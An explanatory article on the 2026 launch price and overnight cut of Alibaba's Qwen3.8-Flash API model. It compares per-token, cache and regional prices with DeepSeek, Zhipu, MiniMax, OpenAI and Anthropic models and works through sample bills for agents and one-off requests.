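# The price of Qwen3.8-Flash and price competition among Chinese AI providers

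## What Alibaba charged and how model use is billed

Qwen3.8-Flash is a low-priced AI model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. It takes in text, images and video and writes text. Developers use it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model, and Alibaba bills them by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. Alibaba launched the model on the evening of 26 August 2026 at 1 yuan per million tokens read and 3 yuan per million tokens written.

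That price lasted less than a day. From noon on 27 August, Alibaba charged 0.8 and 2.7 yuan, according to *阿里云：8月27日12时起下调Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价* (2026), a news flash from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (第一财经). It lists the old and new prices but no reason for the change.

Alibaba had promoted the model on price from the start. On launch night, 紫牛新闻's *全新架构，极致性价比！阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash发布并开源* (2026), a report from a Nanjing news outlet, relayed Alibaba's claim to charge as little as a third of what its rival DeepSeek charged for a similar model. The overnight cut therefore looks like part of a price war, and it may be. But the model is priced per million tokens, and how much a customer saved depends on which tokens the customer was buying.

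### From tokens to a bill

Input is everything the developer's software sends, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Output is everything the model writes, including reasoning tokens, which are the text it produces while working towards an answer. Reasoning tokens are billed at the same rate as the answer, even if the user never reads them. The output column for Flash models in Alibaba Cloud's full price list, *Model inference pricing*, covers "Chain of thought + answer". Qwen3.8-Flash can write up to 262,144 reasoning tokens for one request, according to *qwen3.8-flash*, Alibaba Cloud's reference page for the model. At 2.7 yuan per million tokens, that much reasoning costs 0.71 yuan, not counting the answer.

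The bill is the number of tokens of each type times the price of that type, added up:

$$\text{bill} = \frac{n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{hit}}\,p_{\text{hit}} + n_{\text{store}}\,p_{\text{store}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Here each $n$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ is a price per million tokens. The "hit" and "store" terms apply to input that the provider keeps for reuse, and they are zero for a one-off request.

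A request might contain 100,000 input tokens, the length of a short novel, and produce 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 2,000-token answer, both billed as output. At the launch price, the input cost 0.10 yuan and the output 0.03 yuan, for a total of 0.13 yuan. At the reduced price, the input costs 0.08 yuan and the output 0.027 yuan, for a total of 0.107 yuan, about 18% less. Input makes up most of the bill because there are ten times as many input tokens as output tokens, even though each output token costs over three times as much.

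These are list prices, the published rates before discounts, credits or contract terms. Alibaba Cloud refers customers to its online console for promotions, so some probably pay less. New users in the Beijing region get a million free tokens, worth at most 2.7 yuan. Batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and can wait for, cost half the normal rate, but customers can't combine this with the discount for reused input.

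### Reused input and agents

After processing a stretch of text, a provider can keep the intermediate results and reuse them if a later request begins with the same text. This is called a cache hit, and the provider bills the reused text at a fraction of the normal input price. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* describes two types of caching. Implicit caching is automatic but does not guarantee a hit. With explicit caching, the developer marks a block of at least 1,024 tokens and pays extra to store it. Matching requests then get the discount for the next five minutes, and each hit restarts the five-minute period.

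On most Alibaba models, explicitly caching text costs 125% of the normal input price. A cache hit costs 10%, or 20% if the caching was implicit. Alibaba Cloud lists Qwen3.8-Flash as an exception. Caching costs 1.25 yuan per million tokens and a hit costs 0.1 yuan, which are 156% and 12.5% of the 0.8 yuan input price. These prices are exactly 125% and 10% of the launch input price of 1 yuan, so it looks as if Alibaba cut the price of fresh input overnight and left the cache prices unchanged.

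A cache hit on this model costs 0.1 yuan whether the caching is implicit or explicit. According to Alibaba Cloud, the extra charge for storing text buys more frequent hits and quicker access to that text. The charge is fairly small. Storing text and reusing it once costs 1.35 yuan per million tokens, compared with 1.6 yuan for sending it twice at full price.

This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a code runner. An agent rereads its whole context at every step. Suppose one starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of which the model wrote itself. At the fiftieth step the context is 108,000 tokens long. The fifty requests together contain 2.95 million tokens of input, and about 2.84 million of those were already sent in earlier requests.

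Without caching, the task would cost 2.43 yuan at the reduced price. If every repeat is an implicit cache hit, which is optimistic, it costs 0.44 yuan, almost two thirds of which is for cache hits. At the launch price it would have cost 0.47 yuan, assuming hits already cost 0.1 yuan. The cut of 27 August lowered the input price by 20% and the output price by 10%, but it takes only about 6% off this bill, so customers who run agents saved much less than those percentages.

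### Prices by region

Alibaba sells the model from several data-centre regions, and has two sets of prices for it:

| Yuan per million tokens | Beijing, and "Global" scope in other regions | Singapore, and EU, US and Hong Kong scopes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.8 | 1.094 |
| Output | 2.7 | 3.427 |
| Cache hit | 0.1 | 0.117 |
| Explicit cache creation | 1.25 | 1.458 |

The higher set of prices adds 37% for input and 27% for output. A developer who connects through Frankfurt or Virginia can choose the "Global" scope and pay the Beijing price, so distance from China doesn't explain the difference. Alibaba Cloud explains in its general product guide that the mainland China option keeps both data storage and computing inside the country. The EU and US scopes presumably do something similar for their regions, in which case the surcharge is the price of keeping storage and computing in one region.

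Alibaba probably set the higher prices in dollars. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) lists another Alibaba model at $1.50 per million input tokens, and its Singapore price is 10.938 yuan. That implies a rate of 7.29 yuan to the dollar, at which Qwen3.8-Flash costs almost exactly $0.15 for input and $0.47 for output.

### The hosted model and the published weights

On launch night Alibaba also published model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The weights have a different name, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, though news reports tended to treat the two releases as one product. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, a repackaged copy for home and office computers, reproduces Alibaba's description of the model as an experimental preview of the design for Qwen4, the next generation. Flash-Next handles 262,144 tokens of context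 as published, and up to a million with an extra scaling technique. The hosted Qwen3.8-Flash is the production version, with a million tokens of context by default and built-in tools, according to a partial copy of Alibaba's description from the AI company Interfaze.

The prices of 0.8 and 2.7 yuan apply only to the model Alibaba hosts. Alibaba published the weights of Flash-Next, so other companies can run it at prices they set themselves and compete with the hosted model. Featherless' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) lists it at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, very near Alibaba's overseas price. Cached input costs $0.03 there, nearly twice Alibaba's rate, and the context is limited to 32,000 tokens, so it is a poor substitute for long agent tasks but a workable one for short requests.

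### Flagships and earlier Flash models

Chinese providers typically sell a range of models. The flagship is the most capable and most expensive one generally available, and a Flash model is a cheap one for high volumes of work. In its guide to an earlier generation, Alibaba Cloud recommended its flagship, Max, for complex tasks and Flash for simple ones. In the Qwen3.8 generation, Max costs 12 yuan for input and 36 yuan for output, both twelve times Flash's launch prices.

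Qwen3.8-Flash isn't especially cheap compared with Alibaba's older Flash models. Third-party price lists had suggested that Qwen3.5-Flash cost less, and Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.5-flash* confirms it, listing 0.2 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output when the prompt is no longer than 128,000 tokens. Alibaba prices its older Flash models in tiers based on prompt length, and a tier's rates apply to every token in the request, including output.

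The table lists each model's price by tier and the cost in yuan, without caching, of a thousand short requests (20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each) and a thousand long ones (300,000 input and 2,000 output). The dates are those of the model versions on Alibaba's list.

| Model | Input / output price, by prompt length | 1,000 short requests | 1,000 long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash (July 2025) | 0.15 / 1.5 to 128K; 0.6 / 6 to 256K; 1.2 / 12 to 1M | 6.0 | 384 |
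| Qwen3.5-Flash (February 2026) | 0.2 / 2 to 128K; 0.8 / 8 to 256K; 1.2 / 12 to 1M | 8.0 | 384 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash (April 2026) | 1.2 / 7.2 to 256K; 4.8 / 28.8 to 1M | 38.4 | 1,498 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash (July 2026) | 0.2 / 0.8 to 32K; 0.6 / 2.4 to 256K; 1.2 / 4.8 to 1M | 5.6 | 370 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (August 2026) | 0.8 / 2.7 to 1M | 21.4 | 245 |

Even after the cut, a short request to Qwen3.8-Flash costs nearly four times as much as one to Qwen3.7-Flash, a model about six weeks older. Qwen3.7-Flash is cheaper for every prompt up to 256,000 tokens. Beyond that, Qwen3.8-Flash is the cheapest of the five because its price doesn't rise with prompt length. The flat price also avoids a sudden increase partway through a task. On Qwen3.7-Flash, the fifty-step agent above would pass 32,000 tokens at its thirteenth request, and each token would cost three times as much from then on.

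Prices have also moved both up and down. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.6-flash* lists the April model at six times the input price of its February predecessor for ordinary prompts, and the July model reversed the whole increase for short ones. These prices are from Alibaba's list in late November 2026, and the older models may have cost something different when they were new. That seems unlikely for Qwen3.5-Flash, because the older product guide, from when Qwen3-Max was the flagship, lists it from $0.029 and $0.287, which is 0.2 and 2 yuan at about 7 yuan to the dollar.

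Alibaba would argue that Qwen3.8-Flash is much better than the models it is compared with on price. The company compared it with Qwen3.7-Plus, a mid-range model, and 紫牛新闻 reported that the two perform similarly. Qwen3.7-Plus lists at 2 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output on prompts up to 256,000 tokens, with a temporary 20% discount. By that comparison, Alibaba cut the input price by at least half. Which comparison is fair depends on how well the models do the work and how many tokens they use. If Qwen3.5-Flash could finish the fifty-step task in the same number of steps, the task would cost about 0.13 yuan with explicit caching, compared with 0.49 yuan on Qwen3.8-Flash, but the saving would disappear if Qwen3.5-Flash needed four attempts.

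### The price by December 2026

On 27 November 2026 Alibaba Cloud still listed Qwen3.8-Flash at 0.8 and 2.7 yuan. Alibaba had made Qwen4-Max, its new top model, generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). It charges 10 and 30 yuan for Qwen4-Max, a sixth less than for Qwen3.8-Max. Stan reported that Qwen4-Max's weights are not public, though the company planned to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

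The list had no Qwen4 Flash model. A week later, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) described the nearest equivalent. That model is free to download and use commercially, and it has about half as many active parameters (those used to compute each token) as Qwen3.8-Flash. Alibaba designed it for customers to run on their own machines. In early December Qwen3.8-Flash was therefore still Alibaba's newest hosted Flash model, at the price the company had set the day after launch.

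## List prices of Chinese rivals

DeepSeek, which had made its name with low prices and published weights, raised its API prices sharply on 17 August, nine days before Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Flash. Until then, DeepSeek's cheap model, V4-Flash, had cost the same for input as Qwen3.8-Flash did at launch, and a third less for output. Alibaba's price therefore looks considerably cheaper against DeepSeek's new prices than against its old ones.

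The table gives list prices in yuan per million tokens. DeepSeek has two prices for each item because, since August, it has charged twice as much in peak hours as at other times.

| Model | Dates in 2026 | Cache hit | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | to 16 August | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | 17 August to 10 September | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak | 17 August to 10 September | 0.10 | 3 | 9 |
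| Qwen3.8-Flash | from 27 August | 0.10 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, launch offer | two weeks from late August | – | about 0.5 | about 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, list price | after the offer | – | about 1.0 | about 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | from 10 September | 0.02 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | from 10 September | 0.04 | 2 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | from 19 October | – | 1 | 4 |
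| *Flagships* | | | | |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | from 17 August | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | from 17 August | 0.30 | 9 | 27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | from August | – | 12 | 36 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | from October | – | 13 | 68 |

The V4 prices after the rise are from CloudBase's *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment* (2026). CloudBase is a Tencent developer platform that resells DeepSeek's models, and TechNode reported the same prices for DeepSeek's own API. The earlier V4-Flash price is from Token Plan's price tracker, *DeepSeek API*. The MiniMax and Kimi prices are from TMTPost's *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始*, a November article arguing that Chinese AI companies have stopped competing on list prices and started competing on what a task costs. The GLM prices are approximate conversions at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by DeepSeek's August price lists in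 the two currencies. A dash means the table has no cache-hit price for that model.

The table leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi, so it doesn't show which Chinese company is cheapest. Xiaomi may charge less than any company in the table. TMTPost reported that Xiaomi permanently cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99% in May. For short prompts, Alibaba's own Qwen3.7-Flash also costs less than every model in the table for fresh input and output.

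Several providers have set input prices of about 1 yuan. DeepSeek charged this before August and again, off-peak, from September. Alibaba launched at this price, MiniMax charges it, and Zhipu's dollar price converts to almost exactly the same amount. The companies may have chosen a convenient round number, or they may be watching each other closely. The low-priced models differ more in their prices for output and cache hits.

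The flagship Qwen3.8-Max costs 15 times as much as Qwen3.8-Flash for input and 13 times as much for output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, costs 16 times as much as Qwen3.8-Flash for input and 25 times as much for output, even though Moonshot priced it about a third below its predecessor, K3. The gap is much smaller at DeepSeek, whose flagship, V4-Pro, costs 4.5 times as much as V4.1 Flash for input and 3.4 times as much for output.

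### DeepSeek's August rise

DeepSeek warned API users in early August that prices would soon go up, possibly by a lot, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026). DeepSeek published the new rates on 13 August, together with the finished version of V4-Pro. DeepSeek (2026) set the rates to start at 16:00 UTC on 16 August, which is midnight in Beijing at the start of 17 August. Fortune (2026) gave the date as 16 August and the Reuters reporters Chen and Woo gave it as 17 August, but both dates refer to the same moment.

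Under the new scheme, DeepSeek charges peak prices from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, and half as much at all other times. Even the off-peak prices for V4-Flash are higher than the old ones, by 50% for input, 125% for output and 150% for cache hits. Its peak prices are three times the old ones for input, four and a half times for output and five times for cache hits.

Chen and Woo put the increases at between 50%, for fresh input off-peak, and 1,100%, for cached input on V4-Pro at peak. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported that the V4-Pro price rose from 0.025 to 0.30 yuan. This increase matters even though the price is small, because cached input makes up most of what agents use.

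DeepSeek presented the scheme as a way for customers to schedule their work more flexibly. CloudBase told its customers that the aim was to allocate resources more sensibly and make the service more stable. CloudBase's explanation fits The Next Web's (2026) interpretation of an earlier DeepSeek plan for a peak surcharge, in July. According to The Next Web, DeepSeek runs short of GPUs, the chips that run the models, when too many customers send requests at once, and a higher price moves some of the work to quieter hours.

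A shortage in busy hours justifies higher prices in those hours, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek more than doubled the price of output at night. If the company had only wanted to spread demand, it could have kept the old price off-peak and doubled it at peak. It may have been short of chips around the clock or decided that its old prices were too low, but the reasons it gave don't show which.

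The scheme also made bills harder to predict. APIYI (2026), which resells access to many companies' models, pointed out that a developer can move batch jobs to the early morning, but a reseller must set a price for customers who send requests at all times of day. CloudBase applied the new rates even to customers who had paid in advance. It recalculated what remained of their orders and offered refunds to those who wanted to leave.

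DeepSeek soon eased the scheme by billing all weekend use at off-peak rates from Sunday 23 August, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. This cut peak time from 49 hours a week to 35, about a fifth of the week. The change made little difference to Chinese offices, since seven of the nine hours between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays are still peak hours. Peak hours have little effect on American customers. In New York, they run from 9 p.m. to midnight and from 2 to 6 a.m., according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a guide by Yotta Labs, which rents out GPUs and sells access to models.

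### Alibaba's claim to undercut DeepSeek

Alibaba promoted Qwen3.8-Flash as costing two thirds of DeepSeek's off-peak price and one third of its peak price. This was exactly right for fresh input and output, which launched at 1 and 3 yuan, compared with DeepSeek's 1.5 and 4.5 yuan off-peak and 3 and 9 yuan at peak. The ratios are so exact that Alibaba probably based its launch prices on DeepSeek's. After Alibaba cut its prices the next day, the claim understated the discount, because Qwen3.8-Flash then cost 53% to 60% of DeepSeek's off-peak price and 27% to 30% of its peak price.

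The claim does not hold for cache hits. Alibaba charges 0.1 yuan for them, which equaled DeepSeek's peak price and was twice its off-peak price, so a customer who mostly resends the same text would not have saved two thirds at any time of day.

The comparison was also possible only because DeepSeek had raised its price in August, nine days before Alibaba undercut it. At launch, Qwen3.8-Flash was no cheaper for input than V4-Flash had been on 16 August, and it cost 50% more for output. After the cut, Alibaba's input price was below DeepSeek's old one, but its output price was still 35% higher.

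### Zhipu's half-price offer

Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, released GLM-5.3-Flash on the same evening as Qwen3.8-Flash. Like Alibaba's model, it takes images as well as text, and Zhipu also published its weights. According to APIYI's *glm-5.3 and glm-5.3-flash Are Live* (2026), the list price is $0.15 for input and $0.50 for output, about a ninth of the dollar price of Zhipu's flagship, GLM-5.3.

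Zhipu charged half the list price for GLM 5.3 Flash for the first two weeks, according to *实测比DeepSeek便宜的Qwen 3.8 Flash，卷飞了*, Wallstreetcn's 28 August hands-on review of Alibaba's model. About eight days after the release, CloudPrice's host comparison page, *GLM 5.3 Flash*, listed the model from $0.075 for input and $0.25 for output, exactly half the list price. Those prices are roughly 0.5 and 1.7 yuan, a little over 60% of what Alibaba charged after its cut. Qwen3.8-Flash was therefore not the cheapest new model even in its first week, at least for uncached input and output.

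Alibaba may have cut its price in response to Zhipu, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The dates are consistent with it, and the prices partly are. At launch, Alibaba's input price matched Zhipu's list price, and its output price was about 12% lower. After the cut, both were about a fifth below Zhipu's, which would explain why Alibaba lowered them by different percentages. But the Zhipu prices in this comparison are converted from dollars, and a company responding to a half-price offer might be expected to go lower than 0.8 yuan. Yicai's report of the cut gave no reason for it.

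### DeepSeek's September revision

Zhipu's offer would have ended around 9 September. At noon Beijing time on 10 September, DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with a new model, V4.1 Flash, and lowered its prices. TechNode reported off-peak rates of 1 yuan for input, 4 yuan for output and 0.02 yuan for cache hits, with peak rates twice as high.

DeepSeek cut the price of cache hits by 60%, input by a third and output by only 11%. DeepSeek (2026) attributed the cuts to a more efficient design and said it was passing on the savings. To store cached text, V4.1 Flash needs a quarter of the fast GPU memory and an eighth of the disk space that its predecessor, V4-Flash, needed. It uses 8 billion active parameters when reading and 16 billion when writing, whereas V4-Flash used 13 billion for both, so reading takes less computation per token and writing takes more. The price changes are broadly in line with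 this, although the output price fell slightly despite the extra computation.

DeepSeek's revision kept part of the August increase, and Chinese customers working office hours pay most of it. Off-peak, input and cache hits returned to their prices from before August, but output still cost twice as much as it had then. At peak, V4.1 Flash costs twice the old price for input and cache hits and four times the old price for output. Yotta Labs described V4.1 Flash as cheaper than V4 Flash in every price category, which is true of the prices in force from 17 August but not of the earlier ones.

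This table shows Alibaba's reduced price as a percentage of each DeepSeek price:

| Compared with | Input | Output | Cache hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash before 17 August | 80% | 135% | 500% |
| V4-Flash off-peak | 53% | 60% | 200% |
| V4-Flash at peak | 27% | 30% | 100% |
| V4.1 Flash off-peak | 80% | 68% | 500% |
| V4.1 Flash at peak | 40% | 34% | 250% |

Alibaba's advertised price advantage changed after 15 days. Qwen3.8-Flash still has lower input and output prices than DeepSeek at all hours, but Alibaba now charges five times DeepSeek's off-peak price for cache hits.

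DeepSeek also planned to move V4-Pro customers to V4.1 Flash automatically from 14 September, at the lower price. It dropped the plan before that date and left V4-Pro's prices unchanged, according to Yotta Labs. DeepSeek kept V4.1 Flash's price the same when it updated the model on 17 October. TMTPost counted five Chinese companies that released models between 15 and 24 October, and only Moonshot charged less than for its previous model. The other four, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, did not change their prices.

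### The bill for an agent and for one-off requests

Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is cheaper for everyone, because Alibaba charges less for input and output and DeepSeek charges less for cache hits. Take a million tokens of agent use, of which 96.6% are cache hits (a figure that returns with the US prices), 2.4% are new input and 1% are output. The last two shares are assumptions, but the fifty-step agent described earlier had a similar mix. In yuan, the bills at Alibaba's price and at DeepSeek's off-peak price are:

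$$\text{Qwen3.8-Flash: } 0.966 \times 0.1 + 0.024 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 2.7 = 0.143$$

$$\text{V4.1 Flash: } 0.966 \times 0.02 + 0.024 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 4 = 0.083$$

During peak hours, the DeepSeek bill doubles to 0.167 yuan. A company whose agents use ten billion tokens a month would pay Alibaba about 1,430 yuan and DeepSeek between 830 and 1,670 yuan, depending on how much of that use falls in peak hours.

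Cache hits make up two thirds of the Alibaba bill and less than a quarter of the DeepSeek bill. Alibaba charges an eighth of its normal input price for a cache hit, while DeepSeek charges a fiftieth on V4.1 Flash. Alibaba's flagship has the same ratio, at least in dollars. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives its prices as $0.25 for cached input and $2 for fresh input. To match DeepSeek's off-peak bill without changing its other prices, Alibaba would have to lower its cache price from 0.1 to about 0.04 yuan.

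Which model is cheaper also depends on the time of use. For this mix, V4.1 Flash would cost about 0.10 yuan on average if used evenly through the week. If used only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays in China, it would cost about 0.15 yuan, slightly more than Qwen3.8-Flash. The two models cost the same when about 71% of the use falls in peak hours.

A company that summarises a different document with each request gets almost no cache hits, so a million tokens might be 90% new input and 10% output. On that mix, Qwen3.8-Flash costs 0.99 yuan, while V4.1 Flash costs 1.30 yuan off-peak and 2.60 yuan at peak. The table gives both bills for each low-priced model, except the agent bill where the cache price is missing.

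| Yuan per million tokens of use | Agent | One-off requests |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash before 17 August | 0.063 | 1.10 |
| V4-Flash off-peak | 0.129 | 1.80 |
| V4-Flash at peak | 0.259 | 3.60 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash at launch | 0.151 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash after the cut | 0.143 | 0.99 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, launch offer | – | about 0.63 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, list price | – | about 1.26 |
| V4.1 Flash off-peak | 0.083 | 1.30 |
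| V4.1 Flash at peak | 0.167 | 2.60 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | – | 1.30 |

Alibaba's claim was exact for one-off requests, but it was wrong for this agent from the first evening if a cache hit already cost 0.1 yuan at launch. On that assumption, Qwen3.8-Flash cost 0.151 yuan, compared with 0.129 yuan for V4-Flash off-peak. Even at peak, Qwen3.8-Flash cost 58% of the DeepSeek price instead of a third.

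If output is 1% of all tokens, DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash is lower than Alibaba's for Qwen3.8-Flash once cache hits pass about 75% of the total. At peak they would have to pass 98%, which few customers could manage. Even off-peak, DeepSeek charges 1.3 yuan more per million output tokens, so Qwen3.8-Flash is cheaper regardless of cache hits if output is more than about 6% of tokens. DeepSeek's price therefore suits agents that read far more than they write and can run in the evening, while Alibaba's suits most other work.

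These sums use the same share of cache hits for both models. In practice, the share depends on how long each company keeps stored text and how its system matches new requests to that text. Paying Alibaba to store all the new input, in return for more frequent hits, would raise the agent bill on Qwen3.8-Flash from 0.143 to about 0.154 yuan.

### What list prices leave out

Some customers pay less than the list price. APIYI charges Zhipu's official rates for the GLM models but gives bonus credit to customers who pay in advance, which lowers their real cost to between 83% and 91% of list.

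Other companies also run the open-weight models. Doubleword, which mainly sells batch processing, offers V4-Flash at $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, although it has limited capacity for immediate requests. DeepSeek charged $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak before it withdrew the model, according to its *Models & Pricing*. Doubleword would be over 60% cheaper for one-off requests. But its cache hits cost $0.02, compared with $0.007 at DeepSeek, so the agent in the example would cost about $0.023 at Doubleword and $0.019 at DeepSeek.

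A host that gives no discount for cache hits can be far more expensive. Yotta Labs sells V4-Flash at a flat $0.33 for input and $0.99 for output, halfway between DeepSeek's off-peak and peak prices, and presents the lack of separate cache rates as a convenience. These prices are about 50% higher than DeepSeek's off-peak prices, but if Yotta Labs bills all input at $0.33, the same agent would cost about $0.34 per million tokens, 18 times DeepSeek's off-peak charge.

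The amount of work a model does with a million tokens also varies, because each developer splits text into tokens by its own rules and some models write much more than others before they answer. DeepSeek's October update made V4.1 Flash less wordy, which cut the cost of a typical benchmark task by about a third with no change in list prices.

List prices also don't reflect how long a model takes to finish a job. TMTPost cited a trade outlet's test in which MiniMax M3.1 Flash finished a programming job in about 55 minutes and V4.1 Flash finished the same job in about 121. Each run cost around 6.5 yuan. The test covered only one job, and the models ran in different agent programs, which may explain part of the difference in time.

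## List prices of US models and the US price cuts of 2026

Alibaba also claimed that Qwen3.8-Flash costs 3% as much as Claude Opus 4.6, a former flagship model from the American company Anthropic. The claim is accurate, and the discount on output is even larger. But Qwen3.8-Flash's American rivals were cheap models rather than Opus 4.6, and their prices fell so fast between July and October that two of them ended up costing about the same as Qwen3.8-Flash.

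### The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic kept that price for later versions, and CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks AI models and their use, listed it for Opus 4.8 in June. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the rate used throughout this section, Qwen3.8-Flash launched at about $0.15 for input and $0.44 for output, or 2.9% and 1.8% of the Opus prices. The cut of 27 August lowered those percentages to 2.4% and 1.6%.

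Unlike Alibaba's claim about DeepSeek, this claim also holds for agents. A million tokens of the agent mix used earlier costs $0.021 on Qwen3.8-Flash, 2.5% of the $0.85 it costs on Opus 4.6. This assumes that a cache hit on Opus costs a tenth of the input price, which is Anthropic's usual maximum discount.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is flattering to Qwen3.8-Flash because any Flash model looks cheap next to a flagship. Alibaba's own flagship cost 12 times as much as Qwen3.8-Flash at launch. Opus 4.6 was also an older model, and Anthropic had released better ones without lowering its price. A cheap new model could therefore come close to Opus 4.6 in quality while Opus 4.6 was still priced as a flagship. By August few customers had a reason to choose Opus 4.6, since Anthropic was selling Opus 5 for what appears to be the same price.

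A month earlier, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) had made a similar comparison, claiming that the company's cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched the leading models of a year before at about 6% of the cost per task. Luna's list price was already 4% of the Opus 4.6 price for input and 4.8% for output, only a little above Alibaba's 3%.

The table uses Alibaba's Beijing price after the cut. The GPT prices are from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, as of 27 August.

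| Dollars per million tokens | Cache hit | Input | Output | Qwen3.8-Flash as a share (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.40 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 59% / 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.20 | 2.00 | 12.00 | 6% / 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.40 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 3% / 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 2% / 2% |

Qwen3.8-Flash was 41% cheaper than Luna for input and 67% cheaper for output. These discounts were still large, but far below 97%. Luna was also cheaper than DeepSeek's V4-Flash during Chinese peak hours, when V4-Flash cost about $0.44 for input and $1.32 for output. DeepSeek's price was therefore no longer the obvious one to beat when Alibaba launched its model.

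### The cuts from July to November

Luna had been far more expensive six weeks earlier. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), a research note for investors, compared the output prices of seven US models on 17 July. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the cheapest at $4.25. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, each cost $6, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 cost $50. DeepSeek charged about $0.29 for V4-Flash output at the time, a twentieth of the Luna price.

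The table lists the main changes in order, comparing each new model with the one it most directly replaced.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input, $ per million | Output, $ per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 → 0.20 | 6.00 → 1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 → 2.00 | 15.00 → 12.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (promotion) | 5.00 → 4.00 | 30.00 → 20.00 |
| by 27 September | GPT-6 Sol | 4.00 → 2.00 | 20.00 → 10.00 |
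| by 27 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.20 → 0.10 | 1.20 → 0.50 |
| by mid-October | Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 1.00 → 0.10 | 5.00 → 0.50 |
| by 31 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | 2.00 → 1.00 | 12.00 → 5.00 |
| by 21 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 10.00 → 8.00 | 50.00 → 40.00 |

The July and August figures come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The later GPT prices come from OpenAI's September and November price lists and its October rate card for large companies. Luna's input price fell by 90% and its output price by 92% in about two months.

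The table omits Anthropic's Opus 5 because it probably wasn't a price cut. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) quoted Anthropic's promise of "frontier intelligence" at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model. But *AI* (Parekh, 2026), an issue of a technology newsletter, reported that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 at double the price of Opus. Customers therefore seem to have got a better model at the same price per token. Anthropic lowered the price of Opus with the next version, Opus 5.5, which was on sale by early October.

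Some of OpenAI's prices also rose. When it launched GPT-6, it moved the name Sol to the middle of the range and put a new model, Astra, at the top, priced at $10 for input and $50 for output. In July its best generally available model had cost $5 and $30. A customer who always bought the best model therefore paid twice as much for input in September. The November version cost $8 and $40, still well above the July price. OpenAI made its steep cuts at the bottom of the range, where the Chinese Flash models compete.

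OpenAI also halved the price of reused (cached) input, from 10% of the input price on GPT-6 Sol to 5% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The two models have the same input and output prices, but the cheaper cache hits lower the bill for the agent mix by 28%.

### Efficiency and Chinese competition

OpenAI attributed the July cuts to efficiency. It said GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips, and that this work helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. It also said experiments that Sol ran had raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If the two gains are separate and multiply, they lower the cost by about 30%.

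That is well short of 80%. OpenAI also mentioned better routing of requests and years of earlier improvements, but it had already made the earlier improvements when it set Luna's launch price three weeks before. Efficiency alone also doesn't easily explain why Luna's price fell by 80%, Terra's by 20% and Sol's not at all. OpenAI most likely launched Luna with a large margin and then gave much of it up.

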